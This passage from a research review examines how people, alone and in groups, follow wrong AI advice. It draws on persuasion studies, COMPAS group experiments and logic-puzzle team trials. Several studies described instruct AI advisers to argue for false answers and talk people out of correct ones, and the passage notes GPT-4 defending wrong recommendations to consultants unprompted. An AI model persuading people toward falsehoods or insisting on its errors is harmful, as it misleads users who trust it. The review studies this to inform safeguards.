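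Those rates are high partly because the students had little idea of the answer to the fifth question, and the adviser was right about half the time. The third experiment was a harder test of persuasion because the fifth question was the one each of the 420 students had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 out of 100 on average. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so every student it persuaded switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The researchers randomly decided who received feedback. For some students, they replaced the conversation with a one-line hint that named an answer.

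| Students who gave up their correct answer | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Right after four misleading conversations, students still gave up an answer they felt sure of about half the time. Feedback made them much warier of an adviser that had always been wrong, but it seems to have made them less wary of one that had always been right. That adviser talked 67% of students out of a correct answer when they had feedback, compared with 38% without it.

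People can therefore learn from feedback how good an adviser is overall, but not whether the next answer is one of its rare mistakes. A good record, like a low error rate, gives people less reason to check.

Jones and colleagues found that people's trust in an adviser started high, and most later changes were drops that came when feedback exposed mistakes. They had expected people to start out wary and then gain trust in a helpful adviser.

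Arguing for the truth gave the AI only a limited advantage. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and whether it was right did not depend on its earlier record. The AI won 81% of them when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. This advantage grew with the participant's initial confidence. According to their statistical model, it was about one percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for people who were 90% confident. The main reason was that people who were confident and right were harder to persuade. People who know little about a question are less able to test a false argument.

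Some falsehoods were also hard to defend. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half of its day-10 size. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up the position in 54% of conversations. People can work out the correct answer, day 9, with simple arithmetic, but they can't check a claim about an invented trial that way.

### AI and human persuaders

People also give in to other people, so some of this could be ordinary deference to anyone who argues well. For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited participants online and gave 263 of them either GPT-5 or another participant as an adviser. Everyone received feedback. Over all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them from the start, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. On the first disagreement, before the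 adviser had a track record, they ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50%.

The human advisers had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned, often without knowing much about the subject. Even when they argued for the right answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations. One explained that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". A good track record barely helped them in the final conversation. Those who had always been right won 51% of the time, compared with 45% for those who had been right half the time. The AI won 90% of the time when it had always been right and 55% when it had been right half the time.

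Human advisers were much less convincing when they were wrong. In the final conversation, their success rate dropped from 65% when arguing for the truth to 33% when arguing for a falsehood, while the AI's dropped from 78% to 63%. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, but it fits the earlier point that people who lack the facts often show it, while language models seldom do.

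These human advisers earned a flat rate and may not have tried very hard. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by offering bonuses to the most persuasive people. The study recruited 1,242 Americans for a ten-question quiz in which some participants answered alone and others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On about half of the questions, chosen at random, the persuader had to argue for the wrong answer. The quiz takers could also earn bonuses for accuracy, so they had a reason to resist.

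Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans both when it argued for correct answers, which raised quiz takers' accuracy, and when it argued for wrong ones, which lowered it. Some questions closely resembled a hallucination because the wrong option didn't exist. One asked which civilisation had no written language, the Incan or the "Shiamesh", which the researchers had made up.

In both experiments the AI was told to win. An assistant that hallucinates a trial has no such instruction, so these rates may be higher than those for ordinary mistakes. But GPT-4 defended its wrong recommendations to the Boston consultants without being told to mislead them.

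The rates in this section range from 6% to more than 90%, depending on how sure people were, whether they talked to the AI and what they knew about its record. Because there is no single individual rate to compare with a group's, researchers have to give individuals and groups the same questions and advice to find out whether groups do better or worse.

### Doubt and checking in ordinary use

None of these studies found that people accept every AI answer. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong answers nearly three times as often as right ones, and about half the time they didn't consult the AI. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, most students who saw only a one-line hint kept their answer. People might be more careful still when they use an airline's chatbot or an employer's help tool for something that matters to them and can check the answer against a policy or a website.

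Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the evidence and found few direct studies of people who use these advisors. They separate scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification (checking it), and both from reliance. Of the 18 studies in their table, only two examined scepticism and six examined verification. The others measured whether people followed the advice, which doesn't show whether they doubted it first. It is therefore too early to say whether these users are careless or careful.

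People can doubt an answer and still use it. When Jones and colleagues gave no feedback, students said the adviser that was always wrong made more mistakes than the one that was always right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both about equally often. In a study covered by the review, Liu and colleagues logged how 77 people used a model that sometimes gave them plausible misinformation. The people who relied on it most tended to skip reading the task properly and copy whole paragraphs. Some hesitated over the misinformation before accepting it.

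People can also fail to check an AI's answer when checking would be easy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

In another study in the review, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios. The AI models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, and no more often than people using their usual resources. Some of the gap may come from incomplete descriptions of the symptoms. Too much deference was not the problem in this study, so a remedy that makes people ignore more AI advice could do harm in a setting like this.

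### Warnings and signs of uncertainty

A remedy can reduce over-reliance simply by making people use the AI less. In the earlier example of Omar's thirty claims, he accepted 16 of the AI's 20 right verdicts and 6 of its 10 wrong ones. Suppose a warning makes him overturn half of the verdicts he would have accepted, chosen at random. His over-reliance falls from 60% to 30%, but his score also drops from 20 out of 30 to 15, because he rejects eight more right verdicts and only three more wrong ones. A useful remedy has to make him reject wrong verdicts more than right ones.

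The most direct test in the review by Blanchard and colleagues is a randomised trial by Bo, Wan and Anderson, in which 400 people solved logic problems from the American law-school admission test and estimated quantities in images, with advice from a language model. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on the words the model was least sure of, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each one reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the model's advice. These results suggest that disclaimers and highlighting mainly make people rely less on the model, whether its advice is right or wrong.

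A vague warning may not even do that. People can agree that AI makes mistakes and still not suspect the particular claim they are reading. Kıyak and colleagues found that the standard notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues lowered people's general trust in AI as a source, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them as much as before.

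A hesitant tone has had mixed results. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people defer less in a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues. Nguyen and Do found no such benefit in *Evaluating the Impact of Behavioral Nudges on Students' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in which students in Hanoi saw a wrong answer to a reading question. Of the 49 students who saw a confident version, 45% still chose the correct option, compared with 30% of the 30 who saw a hesitant one. The groups were small, and the difference was not significant. Hedging also has to reflect how likely the answer is to be wrong, because a model that hedges every answer gives users no way to tell which ones to doubt.

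More specific information seems to work better. Cabrera and colleagues told people what kinds of cases an AI tends to fail on, which helped them catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three tasks. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy can also help if the AI is bad. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on spotting lies in game show transcripts, people who relied on a poor AI adviser did worse than they would have alone, but recovered once they learned how accurate it was. A good adviser helped them whether or not they knew its accuracy. But telling people that a model is right 98% of the time gives them even more reason to accept the 2% of its answers that are wrong.

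### Answering before seeing the AI

Another remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with decisions about nutrition, alongside two designs in which people had to wait for the advice or ask for it. The three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Nguyen and Do report that overall accuracy was no better, which suggests that people also rejected some good advice.

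In 2025, Sander de Jong and colleagues found that full or partial AI suggestions during a task improved people's accuracy. But as Nguyen and Do point out, those suggestions led towards the correct answer, so the result is weak evidence about whether people resist wrong ones.

Nguyen and Do did test that in their own small experiment. They gave 151 economics students one multiple-choice question about an English text, with an AI response that argued for a wrong option. Of these students, 72 answered both before and after seeing the response. Thirty of the 72 had also received AI-written guidance on how to approach the text.

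| | Correct before | Correct after | AI's wrong option before | AI's wrong option after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered first (42 students) | 36% | 21% | 40% | 64% |
| Guidance, then answered first (30 students) | 47% | 20% | 23% | 53% |

The number of students with the correct answer fell from 29 to 15, so at least 14 gave it up. Their average confidence barely changed. Students who saw the AI's confident response immediately were right more often (45%), so Nguyen and Do suggest that committing to an answer first may have made the AI's contradiction more unsettling. One question and groups of 30 to 49 students are weak evidence for that explanation. Still, the students who switched show that forming an answer first does not always stop people from giving it up.

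The experiments by Jones and colleagues support the same conclusion with more people and more questions. Every participant had answered all 30 questions before the adviser appeared, and many still gave up correct answers they were sure of. Answering first therefore leaves a lot of harmful switching in place, but the experiments can't show whether it reduces switching, because they had no comparison group that saw the AI first.

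The effect of thinking before consulting the AI may also depend on how much time people have. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) found in an experiment with 393 people that access to a language model from the start helped those who were short of time and hurt those who had enough. Requiring everyone to think first would then be a disadvantage when a decision is urgent. But it leaves a record of what people thought before the AI influenced them, which becomes more useful when several people have to compare their views.

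### Paying people to be right

People might take more care if mistakes cost them money. In three of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants ten cents for each correct answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" earned and lost nothing. With these incentives, participants who had access to the AI answered somewhat more accurately. Correct answers rose from 11% to 16% in one experiment and from 7% to 14% in another. In the two experiments where participants had to request advice, they also asked for it less often.

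The money did little to bring back "I don't know" answers, which reached at most 8% among people with AI advice. In the first of these three experiments, the averages imply that people with the AI lost about 38 cents over the six questions and people without it lost about 8 cents. Both groups could have avoided any loss by declining every question.

The AI in these experiments was almost always wrong, so using it less for any reason would have improved participants' accuracy. The results therefore can't show whether the money made them better at spotting bad advice or only less inclined to take any advice.

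Shaw and Nave's third experiment can distinguish a drop in over-reliance from a drop in all reliance, because the AI was right on some puzzles and wrong on others. They gave some of the 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right advice, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. Unlike the disclaimers, the combination of rewards and feedback reduced over-reliance without reducing all reliance.

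The experiment doesn't show whether the money or the feedback caused the effect. It also used puzzles that a motivated person can solve by thinking harder, whereas Omar couldn't work out whether a trial took place just by thinking about it. Wrong advice still lowered accuracy. Participants with rewards and feedback got 64% right on a puzzle without AI and 46% right when the AI was set to be wrong, a gap of 19 points before rounding. The gap in the control group was 12 points.

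## The view that groups follow wrong AI advice more than individuals do

The strongest evidence for this view is an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who gave people COMPAS predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. Groups followed the wrong predictions more often than individuals did. But COMPAS is a risk score, and participants saw its predictions without any supporting argument, so the experiment can't show how groups respond to fluent prose from a generative model.

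### The same defendants, alone and in groups

Chiang and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants first practised on eight defendants from Florida. For each one, they saw the person's age, race, charges and criminal record along with the COMPAS prediction, made their own prediction, and then learned whether the person had reoffended within two years. COMPAS was right about five of the eight, and participants were right 63.1% of the time on average, so the practice gave them little reason to think that COMPAS was more accurate than they were.

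They then judged six more defendants without feedback and earned 40 cents for each correct prediction. Of the 326 participants, 93 worked alone. The other 233 formed 92 groups, which had to agree on every prediction in a chatroom. The researchers aimed for groups of three, but some people dropped out or went quiet, leaving 49 trios and 43 pairs.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed COMPAS overall | 60% | 73% |
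| Followed it when it was wrong (over-reliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected it when it was right (under-reliance) | 37% | 24% |
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy is not. Groups followed more of the right predictions and more of the wrong ones, and the effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out because COMPAS was right about only 56.7% of the 30 people from whom the researchers drew the six defendants.

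Some agreement with COMPAS would have happened without any advice. In a pilot study, people who never saw its predictions matched them 42.3% of the time. Seeing the predictions therefore seems to have raised agreement among both individuals and groups, with a larger increase in groups.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, a "risk analysis bot" always opened the group chat by repeating the COMPAS prediction, so group members saw the prediction twice and individuals saw it once. Second, assignment was not fully random, because the researchers had originally assigned 22 of the 93 individuals to groups and had them work alone only after they waited five minutes without finding partners.

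### Opening the discussion, supporting a view, breaking a tie

The chat logs help explain why groups followed COMPAS more. Many discussions began with its prediction. One member opened with "one prior, could go either way. machine says will." Others started by saying whether they agreed with the machine, and some groups spent the whole discussion on whether its answer was reasonable. This could be anchoring, but individuals had also seen the prediction before they decided. Discussion could have strengthened the anchoring if the prediction had influenced every member, or weakened it if somebody disagreed, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

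Members also cited the COMPAS prediction to support opinions they had formed from the defendant's record. One argued that a woman would not reoffend because she had been "squeaky clean for 42 years", and added that the machine agreed. When two members disagree, the one whose view matches the prediction has an extra argument.

Some groups used COMPAS to break a tie. In one trio, one member thought the defendant would probably reoffend and another disagreed. The third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first member, still unsure, went along with the others.

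In other groups, a member reposted the prediction during the discussion. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the others may have seen that member as a defender of the AI and felt some pressure to agree. Some groups never mentioned COMPAS and argued only from the defendant's record.

Groups could also overrule the AI. In the discussion that opened with "could go either way", another member objected that this was only the defendant's second offence and that the first was committed as a juvenile. The group then predicted that the defendant would not reoffend. Chiang and colleagues conjecture that a group rejects the AI's advice when one member has a strong opinion against it, and accepts it when members' opinions are weak and conflicting. Nobody on the grant panel has a strong reason to doubt the invented trial, so by this account the panel would probably accept it.

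Tiebreaking alone could explain most of the gap between groups and individuals. Individuals followed about 53% of wrong predictions and rejected the other 47%. This estimate assumes that each group member would have decided as a lone participant did, independently of the others. Trios follow the majority, and pairs that disagree adopt the COMPAS prediction. A pair then rejects a wrong prediction only if both members reject it, which happens 0.47 × 0.47 = 22% of the time, so pairs follow 78% of wrong predictions. Trios follow about 55%. The middle column below shows the average over 43 pairs and 49 trios.

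| | Individuals | Groups, as calculated | Groups, as observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong predictions | 53% | 65% | 68% |
| Followed right predictions | 63% | 77% | 76% |

In this calculation, nobody defers to a colleague or becomes more impressed by COMPAS during the discussion. If the calculation is roughly right, a three-person panel that votes would follow wrong advice only slightly more often than an individual, and most of the extra over-reliance would come from pairs that have to agree. But the assumption of independence is unrealistic, because people who look at the same criminal record tend to notice the same things. Real pairs would therefore disagree less often than the calculation implies. Comparing the pairs with the trios would be a more direct test.

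The findings on cognitive diversity also count against this explanation. Before the main experiment, participants had judged eight nearly identical defendants who differed in race and the seriousness of the charge. Chiang and colleagues classed a group as highly diverse if even its two most similar members had responded to these features in broadly opposite ways. Such groups ought to disagree more and so need a tiebreaker more often, but they followed COMPAS 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other groups.

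The diverse groups followed COMPAS less but were not detectably more accurate. When two defendants had identical records and differed only in race, diverse groups tended to rate the Black defendant as less likely to reoffend, while the other groups rated the two about equally. Only 13 of the 92 groups were highly diverse, and Chiang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these comparisons.

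### Confidence, credit and fairness

Groups followed more wrong advice but were not significantly more confident in the resulting mistakes. Participants, including each group member separately, rated their confidence in each final prediction from 1 to 5. The only significant difference came when people correctly rejected a wrong prediction. Individuals then averaged 3.81 and group members 4.09, a difference that only just reached significance. Rejecting the AI's advice made individuals less sure, and the agreement of colleagues seems to have prevented this in groups.

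After the last case, participants learned what each defendant had really done and divided the credit or blame on a pie chart. For correct decisions, individuals gave COMPAS 89% of an equal share of the credit, and group members gave it 96%. Group members also claimed less credit for themselves. For wrong decisions, individuals and group members did not differ significantly in how much they blamed COMPAS.

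Groups were fairer than individuals by one measure. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points. This is surprising because groups relied more on COMPAS, which is biased. Among the defendants in the pool who did not reoffend, it had wrongly predicted reoffending for 44.4% of the Black defendants and 11.1% of the white ones. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly on the experiment's other measures of fairness.

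### Evidence from other kinds of advice

Long before the COMPAS experiment, researchers had asked whether a second person helps. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared 48 students who flew a simulated aircraft alone with 48 two-person crews. An automated aid told them when to respond to their gauges and map, and six of its instructions were wrong. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. They still followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and having a co-pilot made no significant difference.

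The co-pilots had limited attention because they also had multiplication problems to solve, and they had no direct control because only the pilot could press the buttons. The result shows that adding a colleague doesn't automatically catch errors, but it doesn't show that a colleague makes matters worse, which the COMPAS result suggests.

Studies of human advice suggest the opposite. *The Cost of Collaboration* reports that pairs gave less weight to other people's numerical estimates than individuals did, because the pairs were more confident in their own. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2019) followed this up in *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do*, which reports three studies with 303 pairs and 194 individuals. They propose that pairs understand that an outside opinion adds less to two people's judgement than to one person's. If everyone is equally accurate and works independently,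 one person should give an adviser's estimate a weight of one half, and a pair should give it one third.

Timing may explain why those pairs resisted advice and the COMPAS groups did not. The pairs made a joint estimate before they received the advice, whereas the COMPAS groups saw the prediction first and so had no agreed view to defend.

Independent opinions also made people more resistant to AI advice in experiments on film reviews. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) had people decide whether a review was positive or negative. Some saw only an AI's answer, while others also saw the answer of a person who had judged the review independently. The second opinion reduced over-reliance on the AI but increased under-reliance, especially when it often disagreed with the AI, and accuracy did not change significantly. The reverse happened in the COMPAS groups, where every member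 had seen the prediction before offering an opinion.

In a further experiment, Lu and colleagues let people choose when to see a second opinion. Those who asked for at least one relied less on the AI's wrong answers and did not reject more of its right ones, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. A colleague's view may therefore be most useful to someone who already has doubts.

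### Groups working with language models

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the COMPAS comparison with a language model. Each of the closest studies lacks something required for that comparison.

*From Text to Trust* (2025) tested whether adding prose to a prediction changes how individuals use it. Participants received AI recommendations while predicting people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. Some also read analyses written by a language model, either one at a time or all together. Neither format significantly changed their accuracy or their reliance on the recommendations. This suggests that the COMPAS result might carry over to advice with prose attached. However, several experiments described earlier found that explanations did increase reliance, and the 2025 study did not include groups.

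*Less Deliberate in Teams* (Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) followed 96 students on a data analysis course as they moved between individual and team assignments. Fewer students used a language model in teams (64%) than alone (84%), the opposite of what would be expected if teams relied on it more. But those who did use one in teams reported checking it less. The share who ran tests on its output fell from 59.5% to 20.5%, and the share who checked nothing rose from 3.7% to 8.1%.

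Part of that fall is because the first team assignment involved no programming. A student who ran no tests may also have left the testing to a teammate. The students reported their own habits, so the study doesn't measure how many wrong answers the teams accepted.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports a trivia tournament that directly measured how often groups follow wrong AI advice, but did not compare them with individuals. In it, 23 experienced players formed nine teams. On one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI systems built on language models, with confidence scores and explanations, before giving its final answer. When a team's first answer was correct, it switched to a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time. This figure includes cases where the AI agreed with the team, so it understates how often teams yielded when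 the AI contradicted them. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, the rate rose above 10%.

The players were much less resistant when they had no first answer or little confidence in it, which was about half the time. They then adopted an AI answer in 96.3% of cases, although the AI was right in only 73.4% of them. This fits the conjecture from the COMPAS chat logs that groups defer when nobody has a strong opinion. Most committee members know less about the subject of an AI briefing than keen quiz players know about trivia, so lacking a confident answer may be the more common situation at work.

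### When following more advice pays

Even if groups do follow more wrong advice than individuals, they may still make better decisions, because they also follow more right advice. In the COMPAS experiment, groups followed 13 more right predictions out of every 100, and 15 more wrong ones out of every 100. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the groups' extra reliance changes their accuracy on average by:

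0.13p − 0.15(1 − p)

The groups' advantage is zero when p = 0.15/0.28, or about 54%. Above that accuracy, groups gain more from the right advice they accept than they lose from the wrong advice. At the 56.7% accuracy of COMPAS, the formula predicts an advantage for groups of about one percentage point. The observed advantage was 2.5 points, but the sample is too small to distinguish either figure from chance. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the advantage would be about 10 points.

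A rough calculation from the spread of the participants' results gives a 95% range of about 30% to 78% for the break-even point.

The formula also assumes, probably wrongly, that people would follow the same shares of right and wrong advice however accurate the AI was. The participants had just seen COMPAS get three of eight defendants wrong. With a tool that was nearly always right, individuals would also follow more of its advice, as the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did when feedback showed them that their adviser was reliable. If individuals already follow 95% of the right advice, groups can follow at most five percentage points more. The 10-point advantage is therefore only an illustration.

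Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes do far more harm than others. Suppose the charity uses an AI system to check whether applicants' accounts are in order. The system approves 100 sets of accounts, 90 of them correctly. The charity loses a £20,000 grant if the panel accepts a wrong approval, and pays £1,000 for an unnecessary second check if the panel rejects a right one.

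At the rates from the COMPAS experiment, a group would accept 11.7 more of the right approvals than an individual would, which saves £11,700. It would also accept 1.5 more of the wrong ones, which costs £30,000. The group would make about ten fewer mistakes but leave the charity £18,300 worse off.

If accepting wrong advice does k times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, the groups' extra reliance on the AI does more good than harm only when the AI is right in more than 0.15k/(0.13 + 0.15k) of cases.

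| Cost of a wrong acceptance, relative to a wrong rejection | AI accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| Equal | 54% |
| 5 times | 85% |
| 10 times | 92% |
| 20 times | 96% |
| 50 times | 98% |

Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice can do similar harm. When the panel chooses between the reading scheme and the breakfast club, either mistake leaves it with the worse scheme. Accepting wrong advice does more harm when accepting means acting and rejecting means looking again, as when a finance committee approves a payment or a law firm files a document that an AI has drafted. In such cases, a group can be right more often than an individual and still do more harm by accepting wrong advice more often.

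### Reviewing default judgments with AI help

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) measured both the gains and the losses from AI advice for individual legal reviewers in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can grant the other side a default judgment without a trial. The main trial court in Los Angeles reviews as many as 30,000 such requests a year in debt collection cases, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it.

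The researchers built an assistant with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to check each case against seven legal requirements. It gave a short explanation for every recommendation, with quotations or tables from the case files that the reviewer could look up in the original document. They then trained 66 law students and randomly gave some of them access to the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each.

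Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than unaided students and took about a quarter less time per requirement. They sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a case that unaided students had judged correctly, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They lost less accuracy by accepting wrong advice than they gained by accepting right advice on cases that unaided students got wrong. On six of the seven requirements, they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, so they can't have accepted everything it said.

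Wrongly granting a judgment can cost a person part of their wages, so an assistant that improved average accuracy could still do serious harm if it led students to approve more bad claims. The study found no sign of this, though the numbers are small. Eleven of the reviews involved a defect that should have blocked the judgment, and students with the assistant rejected nine of these, compared with eight for those without it. In another 18 reviews, the creditor had asked for too much money. Students with the assistant caught 17 of these, and unaided students caught 11.

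The law students worked in favourable conditions. The assistant was right on 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the requirement, and the students had more than twice as long per case as the court's own staff. They could also check its claims by reading a quoted line in a file, while the COMPAS participants had nothing on their screens that could show whether a prediction was right. Groups with sources they can check might therefore follow wrong advice less often than the COMPAS groups did. But the law students all worked alone, and members of a panel might each leave the checking to someone else.

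## The view that discussion catches AI errors

The main reason to expect discussion to catch AI errors is that a group has more chances to spot a wrong answer than one person working alone. If a single member spots the mistake and can prove it, the others should drop the answer too. How well this works depends largely on the kind of problem, because a member who is right can't always prove it.

### When one right member is enough

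Some of the best evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, lie on a table showing E, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? Most people choose the E, or the E and the 4, but the right answer is the E and the 7.

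In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave this puzzle to students. Only 9% of those working alone solved it. Among groups of five or six, 70% solved it when they discussed it from the start, and 80% did when each member had first tried it alone. Later experiments also found large gains. Maciejovsky and Budescu reported success rates of 9% for individuals and 50% for groups in 2007, and Mercier and colleagues reported 20% and 63% in 2016.

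These groups did more than adopt the answer of a member who already had it. If 9% of students can solve the puzzle alone, only about 43% of groups of six would include at least one of them, so some groups must have worked out the answer together. Trouche and colleagues studied a similar reasoning problem in 2014 and found that the arguments members exchanged explained the groups' advantage better than their confidence did. This is encouraging for groups that use AI, because it suggests that a confident tone doesn't settle such a discussion.

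Suppose the grant panel asks an AI system to solve the card puzzle. It replies that the rule has two halves and both need checking, so they should turn over the E for the vowel and the 4 for the even number. This sounds methodical, but Lena asks what would happen if the 7 had an A on the back. That card would break the rule, however long the AI's explanation was, and the AI's choice of cards would miss it. Ruth and Omar don't have to trust Lena or know as much as she does, because they can picture the card and see that she is right.

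Now suppose the AI predicts that a small charity applying for a grant will still be running in three years, because its income has risen every year. Omar objects that the charity's founder is about to retire. His objection is true and relevant, but so is the AI's point about income, and many charities survive a founder's retirement. Ruth may find Omar more convincing while Lena sides with the AI, and discussion can't show them who is right.

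Demonstrability is the difference between these two cases. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, list four conditions for it, which Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out in 1986:

- The group agrees on a system for finding the answer, such as arithmetic or logic.
- The group has enough information to reach the answer with that system.
- At least one member knows the answer and has the ability and motivation to demonstrate it.
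- The other members can recognise a correct answer when they see one.

The card puzzle can meet all four conditions. The forecast fails the second because the panel has no information that settles what will happen in three years. Few real tasks meet every condition fully, so Levine and Smith treat demonstrability as a matter of degree. Demonstrability also depends on the people in the group, since three novelists may not understand a proof that convinces three accountants.

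The invented reading trial falls in between, because a search of the journal's contents would nearly prove that it doesn't exist. Discussion would expose the error only if it led somebody to search.

### How many members it takes

Researchers use simple rules to describe how groups combine their members' answers. Under "truth wins", a group gets the right answer if one member proposes it. Levine and Smith report that this rule fits algebra and other problems where the right answer is obvious once somebody explains it. For vocabulary, general knowledge and analogies, a member with the right answer usually needs a second person's support, a rule called "truth-supported wins". On matters of judgement, such as jury verdicts, groups often follow "majority wins".

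These rules give very different results for the same people. Suppose each of five members independently has a 30% chance of rejecting a wrong AI answer and finding the right one.

| Members needed to convince the group | Chance that the group is right |
|---|---|
| One (truth wins) | 83% |
| Two (truth-supported wins) | 47% |
| Three (majority wins) | 16% |

One person working alone would be right 30% of the time, so the group does much better than an individual under the first rule and much worse under the last. Assuming independence is generous, because members who have all read the same AI explanation may make the same mistake.

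Checking a claim in a briefing is often more like answering a general knowledge question than solving an algebra problem. If only Ruth says she has never heard of the trial, Omar and Lena can reasonably reply that nobody knows every trial. If Omar hasn't heard of it either, and he follows this research, her doubt is harder to dismiss.

Levine and Smith give several reasons why larger factions tend to win when nobody can prove who is right. Larger factions have more arguments and more speaking time, and they can make life more or less pleasant for the others. People in a minority may start to doubt themselves, and a group that wants to finish can agree fastest by adopting the majority view. An AI could strengthen a faction in some of the same ways, by supplying extra arguments and making the faction look larger.

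Groups may be especially good at discarding wrong answers. *Basic Concepts In Group Problem Solving* (Laughlin, 2011) concludes that cooperative groups solve a wide range of problems better than individuals. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared how well four-person groups and sets of four people working separately could find a hidden rule. The groups found correct rules about as well as the second-best of the four individuals, and rejected implausible rules as well as the best individual did.

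Levine and Smith describe such a task with playing cards. The hidden rule might be "diamonds" and the first card the four of diamonds. A member who suspects that the rule is "fours" can test this by playing the four of spades, which the experimenter will say breaks the rule. Until then, "fours" fits the evidence as well as "diamonds". Groups often choose between such rules by counting supporters. A persuasive AI error is similar to a wrong rule that fits every card so far, because members may need new evidence to reject it, however well they argue.

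### An experiment with logic puzzles and a simulated chatbot

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues tested how individuals and teams of four used AI advice on 19 logic puzzles, including number patterns, deductions and anagrams. The participants were Master's students who met in person at their university. A simulated chatbot showed them prepared answers with explanations. Thirteen of the answers were correct and six were wrong. The researchers made the first nine correct to build trust.

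Every participant first had a minute to answer each puzzle privately and rate their confidence. The next two minutes depended on the arrangement:

- Individuals saw the AI's answer and gave a final answer of their own.
- AI-first teams saw the AI's answer, discussed the puzzle and agreed on a final answer.
- Group-first teams discussed the puzzle for a minute and agreed on an answer. They then saw the AI's answer and had another minute to agree on a final one.

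One puzzle was to find the pair of numbers that didn't belong among 11:22, 01:11, 15:51, 16:61 and 22:54. The intended answer is probably 16:61, because no clock shows 61 minutes past the hour. Anyone who notices this can explain it to the team in one sentence. But a stubborn teammate could reply that 22:54 is the only pair without a 1, so even a logic puzzle may not be fully demonstrable if people don't agree on what counts as a solution.

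Individuals with AI got 69% of the 19 puzzles right in the end, about the same as the AI alone (68%). AI-first teams got 79% right and group-first teams 75%. Teams gave up fewer correct first answers for the AI's wrong ones than individuals did, and they were not significantly more likely to keep a wrong first answer when the AI was right. These results are what we would expect if discussion catches AI errors.

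The sample was very small, however, and its exact size is unclear. Natali and colleagues report 46 students, 22 working alone and the rest in six teams. But their statistical tests imply 57 answers from AI-first teams and 76 from group-first teams. At 19 puzzles per team, that makes seven teams, three AI-first and four group-first. Their average of 2.71 women per team also fits seven teams (19 women in total) but not six.

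With so few teams, one unusually able student could have noticeably changed the results. Neither kind of team was significantly more accurate than the AI, and the researchers did not report directly testing whether teams were more accurate than individuals.

The results also support discussion less strongly than Natali and colleagues suggest when they describe deliberation with peers as apparently the most powerful way to improve performance. The group-first teams are the best check, because they agreed on an answer before they saw the AI's. Combining their members' private answers, weighted by confidence, would have produced 38 errors across the four teams. Discussion cut this to 32, and the minute with the AI then cut it to 19. The AI stage removed more than twice as many errors as the discussion before it, although the teams were still talking during that stage.

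### Why talking first works both ways

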